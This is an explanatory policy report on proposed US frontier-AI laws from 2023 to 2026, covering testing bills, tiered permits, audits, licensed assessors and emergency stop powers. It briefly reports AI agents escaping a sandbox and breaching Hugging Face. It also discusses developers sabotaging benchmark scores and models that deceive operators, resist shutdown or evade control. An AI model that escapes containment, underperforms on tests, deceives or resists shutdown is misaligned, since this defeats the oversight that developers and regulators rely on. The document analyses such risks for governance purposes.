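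Descriptions of the bill often make it sound stricter than it is. Biometric Update refers to "pre-market approvals", but the department would not approve anything. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that developers would have to submit systems for testing before deployment. That is a reasonable account of what the sponsors wanted, but whether the bill would require it depends on how the department interpreted the duty to "participate", which the bill leaves undefined. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025) mentions only that developers would submit product information before deploying.

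The department might still be able to delay a release by asking for more material, because a developer that had not answered a request for its weights would be out of compliance and could not deploy. Officials could ask only for what was necessary to carry out the programme, and a developer could challenge a request that looked like a pretext. Chemical Facility Security News concludes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight, but that the duty to provide information, together with the fine, makes it "a de facto regulatory scheme". That is a fair description of the disclosure requirements, but on safety the bill amounts to registration with a compulsory inspection, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

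### From the bill to December 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and *S. 2938*, on the bill tracker Legisletter, lists no later action. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which ran until after the November elections.

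A Senate hearing on 30 September dealt partly with one of these incidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The bill's ban on deployment would not have stopped OpenAI from running those agents in its own tests. The department could have asked for information about the model beforehand, but it could not have ordered the company not to run the agents.

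Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill at that hearing. He also dismissed the voluntary safety accord that AI executives had signed at the White House the day before, saying companies could simply stop being "morally bound". Hawley spent more of his time on liability. In October he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that committed or attempted hacking offences.

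The liability bill requires no licence, and the government would have to make its case in court. It would work well alongside the testing bill, because a developer that had received a federal report on its model's hacking ability could hardly claim later that it had no reason to know. Hawley also objected to proposals that would let AI companies help write their own industry's rules, echoing his 2023 warning about regulatory capture.

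Hawley's other recent proposals concern data centres. In February 2026 he and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centres supply their own power so that they do not raise other customers' bills. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that he called for a moratorium on data centres in November. A moratorium could limit the compute available for training, but it would not involve examining any model.

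The committee had apparently not acted on the testing bill by 4 December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) counts 56 Democratic Senate seats in the new Congress, four short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for frontier-model safety bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Any such bill would need President Trump's signature or a veto override, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

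## How would tiered permits have worked?

Blumenthal and Hawley left most details of their licensing system to a later bill. The Center for AI Policy, which had pressed them for specific criteria, wrote a full draft bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, and announced it in April 2024. The draft would have created a new federal agency, sorted AI models into four tiers by how dangerous they seemed, and required developers to get permits for the upper tiers.

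The tiered permit plan was model legislation, a text that an outside group writes in the hope that members of Congress will adopt it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the plan as the group's own, and it had no sponsor in Congress when it came out. A web page titled *The Dawn of Regulation* wrongly calls it a Senate bill led by Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters.

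The permit system resembles one in the action plan that Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, wrote for the State Department and published in March 2024. Gladstone recommended that a new agency require permission to train and deploy models above one compute threshold, and that Congress outlaw training above a higher one. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) says the model bill corresponds to the plan's fourth "line of effort", though the group did not agree with everything in the 284-page plan. The bill's top two tiers are similar to Gladstone's, since the bill would have required permits for one and set conditions for the other that probably no developer could have met.

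### Four tiers

*RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, went through the draft clause by clause, supporting most of its aims and criticising many of its details. It described the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Initial test | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | The final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | The run used at least 10^24 FLOP and the model met no test for a higher tier | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
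| High concern | The model had a capability that could pose a major security risk, or was at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | Meet special deployment rules, due within 30 months |

The threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the 10^26 in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, and thezvi thought it too low. But a developer that crossed it would not yet have needed a permit. Before training, it would have had to tell the agency who was training the model and where, the most compute it would use, the model's purpose and its expected final benchmark scores. If the model reached 80% in monthly tests on any benchmark listed in the draft, the developer would have had to stop training and report it, and the model would have moved up to the high-concern tier.

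The draft used compute to determine which training runs to watch, then used monthly tests by the developer to determine which of those runs needed a permit. The tests partly made up for the lack of a finished model to assess at the training stage, but the method depended on developers testing honestly. The draft made it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to escape scrutiny, and thezvi thought it should have been a felony.

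For the top tier, the agency would consider whether a model's architecture was fundamentally safe and whether the developer had mathematical proofs that the model was robustly aligned, or would reliably do what its developers intended. It would also consider whether the model was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate by itself, or speed up science enough to endanger national security. In thezvi's view, practically no model in that tier could meet any of these conditions, so the rules amounted to a ban until someone invented better methods.

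The agency's head could change the thresholds without a new law. The head had to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate, but the draft did not expressly require the agency to relax thresholds that had become needlessly strict. A new rule could take effect at once, without the usual waiting period for major rules, if delay would leave a major security risk in place. Congress could still overturn the rule. The agency could then issue a replacement as a new rule if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20%. For example, if Congress had struck down a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could have issued one of 1.2 × 10^24. thezvi wanted that provision removed.

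### Four permits

A developer of a high-concern model would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit was narrow.

The hardware permit would have covered one collection of machines, and the owner would have had to apply again before adding to it substantially. The training permit would have covered one system with the features named in the application, and the weights permit would have let the holder keep one set of weights. The deployment permit would have covered a final version of the model and a specific set of users, so a company with permission to serve researchers could not simply have opened the same model to everyone. A grandfather clause would have exempted systems that already existed when the law took effect.

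The proposals from the 2023 hearings mostly did not cover a company's in-house use of its own model. The weights permit would have covered it, because a developer would have needed the permit as soon as it had weights to keep. Using a frontier model without a permit would also have been an offence.

Applicants had to file different evidence for each permit:

- For hardware, the agency would look at how the owner checked its customers, protected its computers from hackers and guarded the site against theft.
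- For weights, it would consider how dangerous they were, how the holder would prevent theft, and whether the holder knew its customers' real identities and kept out anyone without a permit.
- For training, the developer would state the greatest capabilities it intended the model to have, explain why they were safe, and give a theory predicting how they would develop. It would also file a compute budget, a schedule, a plan to stop if the results departed from the predictions, and protections against the model escaping during training.
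- For deployment, the developer would give evidence that the model was robustly aligned, and plans to trace its use, monitor it and shut it down. The agency would also assess whether the model could advance AI research, spread by itself or help someone cause a catastrophe.

The agency would turn this evidence into scores. It would also give credit for plans to insure against harm and report incidents, a record of forecasting capabilities correctly, and the applicant's resources and reputation. It could demand outside audits, penetration tests of the developer's systems, limits on compute, or watermarks on the model's output. If it did not require one of the listed precautions, it would have to explain why.

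The draft left the agency to write the scoring rules, including the requirements for approval. An aircraft maker that meets the FAA's published requirements is entitled to its certificate, but a developer with a complete application could still have lost points for its reputation. thezvi worried that officials could use this to reward insiders or punish a company the administration disliked. He also saw the case for some discretion, since a determined developer can usually get around a purely technical rule.

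The draft relies on judgment, as the FDA does, but unlike the FDA it generally does not weigh benefits. A model that might speed up cancer research would apparently have received no credit for it. The exception was open-source models, for which the agency would have had to consider both the risks and the benefits to society of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development.

### Fast track and fees

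Developers of specialised systems could have used a form of less than two pages. The draft's examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. This would have spared the agency from examining a weather model as closely as a chatbot that can answer questions about virology. thezvi objected that the purpose of a model does not determine what it can do. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments he published, gave the example of a model built to predict supply and demand. Such a model would work best if it could forecast much of the world.

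Applicants would have paid fees, with exemptions for research, fast-track and open-source applications and some support for small businesses. When the magazine *Reason* attacked the bill, Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, defended it in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, saying that it explicitly exempted weather models. According to thezvi, weather forecasters on the fast track would still have had to file the short form.

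### Who would decide, and how fast?

The president would have nominated the agency's head, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior staff could not have owned AI stocks, worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobbied for three years after leaving. These rules addressed Hawley's complaint about regulatory capture, but they would have kept out many of the people who best understood the models. The agency could have offset some of this by hiring faster than usual and paying up to 150% of the normal base rate for many posts.

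Three people called "AI judges" would decide each application. The agency would pick them at random and assign private technical evaluators to help them. The judges would have 60 days to approve the application, approve it with conditions, ask for revisions or refuse it.

The draft acknowledged that the agency might lack the capacity to meet that deadline. If the decision was late, the developer would presumably have had to wait, as a drug company does for FDA approval. Robins welcomed a structure in which disputes tended to end without a permit.

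A refused applicant could appeal to a standing board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. thezvi objected to giving applicants these extra chances. Criminal defendants get them because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but he thought wrongly releasing a dangerous model was worse than wrongly refusing a permit. According to Robins, however, the draft also gave a second official legal standing to challenge the head of the agency for not being cautious enough.

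### One model from registration to refusal

Suppose a company called Larch plans to train a general-purpose model with 100 billion weights on five trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the run needs 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is three times the medium-concern threshold, and there is no sign that the model will be near the frontier. Larch registers its plan and starts training without a permit.

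Larch tests the model on three of the listed benchmarks each month. After one month the model scores 48%, 55% and 39%. After two months it scores 66%, 71% and 52%. In the third month it scores 74%, 82% and 61%. The average is 72%, but one score above 80% is enough to make the model a high-concern system, so Larch stops the run and reports the result.

To resume, Larch applies for a training permit and for permits covering its computers and its half-trained weights. Its original plan predicted a top score of 70%, so it loses points for forecasting. The judges approve the applications on the 60th day, on condition that Larch stops again if any score exceeds its new forecast by five points. Larch finishes training with a top score of 87%.

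Larch now wants to deploy its model and is considering two applications, one to offer it as a paid online service and another to publish the weights. Suppose the agency awards up to ten points for each of the eight deployment considerations and requires a total of 50. The draft contained no such numbers, and for simplicity the example leaves out the points for insurance, reputation and so on.

| Consideration | Online service | Published weights |
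|---|---|---|
| Evidence of robust alignment | 6 | 0 |
| Tracing use | 8 | 0 |
| Preventing use where AI safety law is inadequate | 7 | 0 |
| Preventing risky modifications | 7 | 0 |
| Monitoring and shutdown | 9 | 0 |
| Low risk of advancing AI capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Low risk of surviving or spreading by itself | 8 | 8 |
| Low risk of direct catastrophic harm | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 58 | 21 |

The judges grant Larch a permit for the online service but refuse permission to publish the weights. The zeros follow thezvi's reading of the draft. The developer cannot control what others do with public weights, including retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Even with full marks on the other three considerations, published weights could get at most 30 points. The draft told the agency not to reject open-source models automatically, so the judges could have made an exception, but they would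 have had to set aside most of their own scoring.

The online service passes only because the required total is 50. At 60 it would fail too. The agency had to update its criteria at least once a year, so Larch might start training under one set of rules and apply for deployment under another. The FAA normally avoids this by holding an aircraft to the requirements in effect on the date of application.

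### Crimes, lawsuits and emergencies

If Larch published the weights anyway, its managers could face prosecution. The draft made it a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, to train a model after a refusal, knowingly break a permit's conditions, lie in an application or defy an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. As thezvi pointed out, this gave a developer that expected a refusal a bad incentive not to apply, because it would risk a lighter sentence.

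People harmed by a model could have sued, and so could the government. Developers would have been strictly liable, except for good-faith errors. Courts could have ordered any responsible company to pay the full damages, and could have added punitive damages. A developer could not have defended itself by showing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment. Because a permit would not have ended this liability, developers who held one would still have had a reason to look for dangers the judges had missed.

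The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium. The agency's head could also act before the president did. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* claimed that the head could, on their own, shut down the frontier industry for six months, while Green-Lowe said the head's powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

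The agency would keep a register of high-performance AI chips to know who had enough hardware to train a frontier model. According to Reason, anyone who bought, sold or gave away a single covered chip without the required form would commit a crime. Robins pointed out that developers might get around any such register by learning to train large models on many scattered computers. thezvi expected that method to remain too inefficient for the most dangerous models for some time.

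### The 2025 successor

In April 2025 the group published a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It kept the new agency (now called the Frontier AI Administration), permits for deployment, hardware rules, liability and emergency powers. It added compensation for innocent parties harmed by the government's emergency actions.

The new bill applied to far fewer developers. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as developers of narrow AI with limited applications. Larch's model would have cost far less than that to train. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the model's 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $4 million. At the same prices, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 700 times the old threshold for registration.

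A spending threshold is easy to check in a company's accounts and spares small developers the paperwork. But it goes out of date faster than a compute threshold, because both cheaper chips and better training methods let a developer build a more capable model for the same money.

The 2024 draft had private evaluators help the judges, but the new bill would also have required independent auditors to certify first that a developer had enough safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. The government would then have reviewed the audit and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing the deployment permit. This would have moved much of the technical work out of the agency but left the final decision there. The group's description of the new bill includes neither the four tiers nor a separate training permit, so the deployment permit was its main control.

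In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy admitted that its bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The group still offered to help any office that wanted to use a small part of the bill, and did not insist on having its own name attached.

### The Romney group's tiers

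In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) also proposed a licence, with a much narrower purpose. Their framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. Developers could train a model after notifying the government, but would need a licence to release it.

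The tiers in this plan would have determined how widely a developer could share its model. The developer of a low-risk model could get a licence to publish the weights, while a riskier model might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. Reviewers would consider only whether the developer had put in enough safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats.

On 19 December 2024 the group turned its framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which lapsed when the sitting Congress ended two weeks later. The bill kept the compute threshold and the focus on weapons and hacking, and added radiological threats, but dropped the licence and the tiers.

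A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design a test for covered models. Before deploying one, a developer would have to run the test and send the office written notice and the results. The office could then review the model, but would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If it found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, it could prohibit deployment. It would not have to review every model, however, and developers would not need its approval.

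The bill banned deployment only of models that the office had already prohibited, so developers would not have had to wait for a review to finish. The commerce secretary could set timelines by regulation, and might have used that power to impose a waiting period. Without one, a developer could have submitted its notice and test results one day and published the weights the next, and a later prohibition would have come too late to retrieve them.

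The bill therefore required testing and notice, and let the office prohibit a model's deployment. After a prohibition, the burden of proof passed to the developer. It could submit new material for a second review, which the office had to complete within 90 days, or appeal to the commerce secretary, who had another 90. The model stayed off the market during either process. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations carried penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill authorised $50 million for the office.

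The prohibition was also less flexible than the licence it replaced. As in the later Hawley–Blumenthal bill, "deploy" covered any access outside the developer's custody, so a developer could not give a prohibited model even to a vetted customer. The framework's middle tiers would have allowed a hospital or a defence laboratory to use a model too dangerous for the public. The bill let the office explain its objections and give technical feedback, but gave it no express power to approve limited access.

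The office would judge a model by comparing its danger with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose that, using ordinary sources, 10 of 100 volunteers can complete a harmless stand-in for a step in making a biological weapon, and that 30 can do it with a new model. After the developer adds safeguards, the number who succeed with the model falls to 12. The model still raises the risk above the baseline, and the office would have to decide in its scoring rules whether two extra successes were too many.

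The baseline excludes covered models, so a developer could not excuse its model by showing that a competitor's covered model already gave the same help. But it includes models trained below 10^26 operations. As those improve, people can do more without a covered model, so the baseline rises and a new frontier model appears to add less danger. Larch's model, trained with one thirty-third of the threshold compute, could have raised the baseline without facing a review.

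Only Congress could lower the threshold, but the commerce secretary had to recommend any needed changes at least every two years. The bill also required owners of large data centres to report the centres' locations, and chip sellers and cloud companies to check their foreign customers. A data centre counted as large if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. It would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at that speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of it.

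The narrow list of risks gave the office something specific to test for, and the bill barred it from requiring tests for anything else. A model that deceived its operators or resisted being shut down would have passed unless it also helped with weapons or hacking. The Center for AI Policy's judges would also have considered alignment, self-replication and the acceleration of AI research. Under the Romney group's bill, the office would have studied unforeseen dangers and reported to Congress, with the first study due within three years of enactment, but it could not have prohibited a model because of them.

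## How do the 2026 proposals replace permits with audits and stop orders?

The Center for AI Policy wanted to keep a frontier model off the market until the government approved it. Under most of the proposals that AI companies and members of Congress put forward in 2026, the developer tests its model, publishes the results, brings in an outside assessor and releases the model when it chooses, without government approval. The government can intervene, but it has to find grounds and act on them. If it is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large company, the model stays available.

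Politics explains part of the change. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in the House, said that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits. A developer can accept an audit and still decide for itself whether to release a model.

### Amodei's comparison with the FAA

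In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate to require models to pass tests before release, but for the next two years his company, Anthropic, asked for less. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* of 10 June 2026, Amodei explains that nobody knew at the time what form the risks would take, so an early law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported state laws, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, that made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents.

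By June he thought the risks had arrived. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he believed could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow. He now wanted Congress to model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA, with compulsory technical tests and audits. If a model did not meet high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

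Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The power to block a model would cover only those four risks, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon be more like weaponisable nuclear material than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

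Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. President Trump had just signed an executive order that, as Quartz noted, asked developers only for voluntary access to models before release.

### What could the agency block?

With the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a longer policy document, the Advanced AI Framework, which sets out duties based on the airplane comparison. These would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small companies and most universities. Anthropic suggested that Congress might later add a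 threshold based on capabilities.

The developer would test its own models for the four risks and publish a summary when it released a much more capable model or weakened its safeguards. At least every six months, it would also publish a report on the remaining risk across all its models, including any substantially riskier ones used only in-house. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

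This schedule doesn't require the evaluator to finish before the developer releases a model. A developer could publish its risk report in January, have it reviewed in February and release a stronger model in March. The first independent opinion on the new model might then come after July's report.

Anthropic offered several options for the power to block models and left the choice to policymakers. In its main option, an agency would look for four kinds of violation: the developer did not produce the required documents or evaluation; the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

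The agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. The bar on further deployment comes closest to a licence, because a developer that skipped its evaluation could lose the right to release its next model, though only after the agency had noticed the violation and acted.

Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency, one of which would stop it from acting on its own assessment of risk. For example, the agency's biologists might think a model could help someone make a pathogen, while the developer and its evaluator both conclude that it is safe. The agency could not block the model if the developer had published everything on time and the evaluation was properly done. Congress could leave out this restraint, but then the agency would have the broad discretion that Anthropic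 wanted to avoid.

Another restraint would require the agency to sue for any remedy. In an emergency, it might be allowed to impose temporary measures, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. Anthropic suggested that policymakers could start with a lighter version and revisit the question as models improved and evaluators gained experience.

### The October draft

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require a judge's approval before the government could block a model's release or use, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The government would need to show an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers would still have to test their models, publish findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep their systems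 secure.

The draft was narrower than the June framework because it required the risk to be imminent, and that could matter more than the judge's involvement. In the June framework, a finding of "significant risk" was one of the four violations, and the risk did not have to be imminent. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives real help with a biological weapon, and that an attacker would still need a year of laboratory work. The risk is significant on the day of release, but a judge might well decide that it is not imminent.

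The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. In June Anthropic had opposed such overrides unless Congress enacted a federal regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in its framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable". He said it went further than other frontier labs had, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was then before the House.

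### How much of the FAA model is left?

Anthropic's June framework has no equivalent of the certificate an aircraft maker must get from the FAA. Each developer would write its own safety framework, and the agency could stop a release only after finding a violation. Anthropic's proposal does keep the outside technical check, and its evaluators would be more independent than the manufacturers' employees who do some of the FAA's work. It also keeps a version of the FAA's power to ground aircraft.

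The October draft provides a weaker power to stop a model than the FAA's power to ground aircraft. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own order, without first persuading a judge. Under the draft, a model would stay in use while a court decided whether to stop it.

The FAA comparison fits Amodei's essay better than either of the texts that followed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called Anthropic's plan "FAA-style", with a government able to stop or undo the release of a model that failed its tests. That description is right about the powers Anthropic was willing to give the government, but it leaves out that an aircraft stays on the ground by default.

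### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's, would require frontier developers to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the evaluator could not block deployment. The developer would therefore still decide whether to deploy a model after a bad result, as it would under the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, but such rules could require developers to take a test without requiring them to pass it.

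A compulsory test puts some pressure on companies even without a government veto. A company that released a model after a government laboratory had found it dangerous would have trouble defending itself in court or explaining its decision to customers. How much trouble would depend on whether anyone outside the government saw the result. The institute also noted that most of what OpenAI's regime would need did not yet exist, including defined thresholds and institutions to do the assessments, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

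### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the most developed bill on 4 June, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. Licensed auditors would check every six months whether those companies were following their own safety plans. CAISI would oversee the system, and the bill would give it a legal basis and $300 million over three years.

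In return for these duties, the draft barred states from regulating how developers build AI models. The main duties and the ban would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two technology trade groups among the supporters and the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of preemption. Ted Lieu, who had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte, joined other Democrats in saying the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state law.

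The sponsors split up the draft, which would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July after seven weeks of consultation. According to Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption and sharpened the auditing rules, and Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats. One of them, Scott Peters of California, called the bill targeted in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

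### Three sizes of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It sorts the models' developers by money, measured over the previous three years and including affiliated companies.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
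|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor |

A developer has to meet both financial tests to move up a class. A laboratory that had raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest class and would not need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's June framework would have covered the same laboratory because meeting either test was enough.

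A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. The under secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds but, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, only Congress could lower them.

All frontier developers would have to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments they had made under a safety framework. They would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the under secretary, compared with 15 days in Anthropic's framework, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives were at risk.

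The bill would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This is the only step the bill requires before a company can legally proceed, and it is pure registration. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the under secretary could not reject an honest one. A company that never filed would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is 0.365% of the smallest amount that a large developer has spent on AI.

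The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. A company could make the audit easy to pass by promising little, so the bill has the under secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Large developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from in-house use about every three months. Violations of the reporting and audit rules carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

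### A licence for the assessor

The FRONTIER Act would require a licence for the assessors who check developers, rather than for the developers themselves. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. To get the licence, an applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The under secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The assessor would therefore carry the burden of proof that earlier proposals put on the developer.

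The IVO has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, both for models in public use and for models used only by the developer's own staff and systems. It reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to state whether that is adequate. The developer must publish each report with sensitive material removed.

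The bill's standard for safeguards is closer to the FDA's than to the FAA's. Safeguards pass if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. For example, a model with $20 billion in anticipated benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. At a 3% chance, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail. The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, or any way to compare money with deaths, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same model.

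A bad report does not stop a release. The bill penalises a developer that refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access or fails to respond, but does not expressly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. It also calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". An under secretary might use that phrase to make some recommendations binding, but it appears in the part of the bill on licensing assessors, and a developer would surely contest the reading. The IVO thus has less authority than the Boeing employees who may issue airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf.

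An IVO does have a strong reason to report problems. If a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, the under secretary must revoke the IVO's licence, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. Courts would be a weaker check, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

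The assessments could take a long time to begin. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its licence three months later, today's very large developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire one. If no applicant qualified for a licence, developers would never have to hire one.

### Emergency orders

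The FRONTIER Act would give the power to stop a model to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in Anthropic's October draft. The model must contribute to the harm by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An IVO that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

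Most earlier bills did not cover models that developers used only in-house. This one does, so a secretary who learned in time that test agents were breaking out of their sandbox could order the developer to shut them down. But the agents would have to threaten harm on the scale the bill requires, and the July breach of Hugging Face probably would not have qualified.

Much would depend on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Read literally, the definition requires only that the risk be present, even if the disaster is years away. That would cover the model in the earlier example, whose user needs a year to make a weapon. A court might decide that Congress meant something more urgent, since the literal reading makes almost every catastrophic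 risk imminent.

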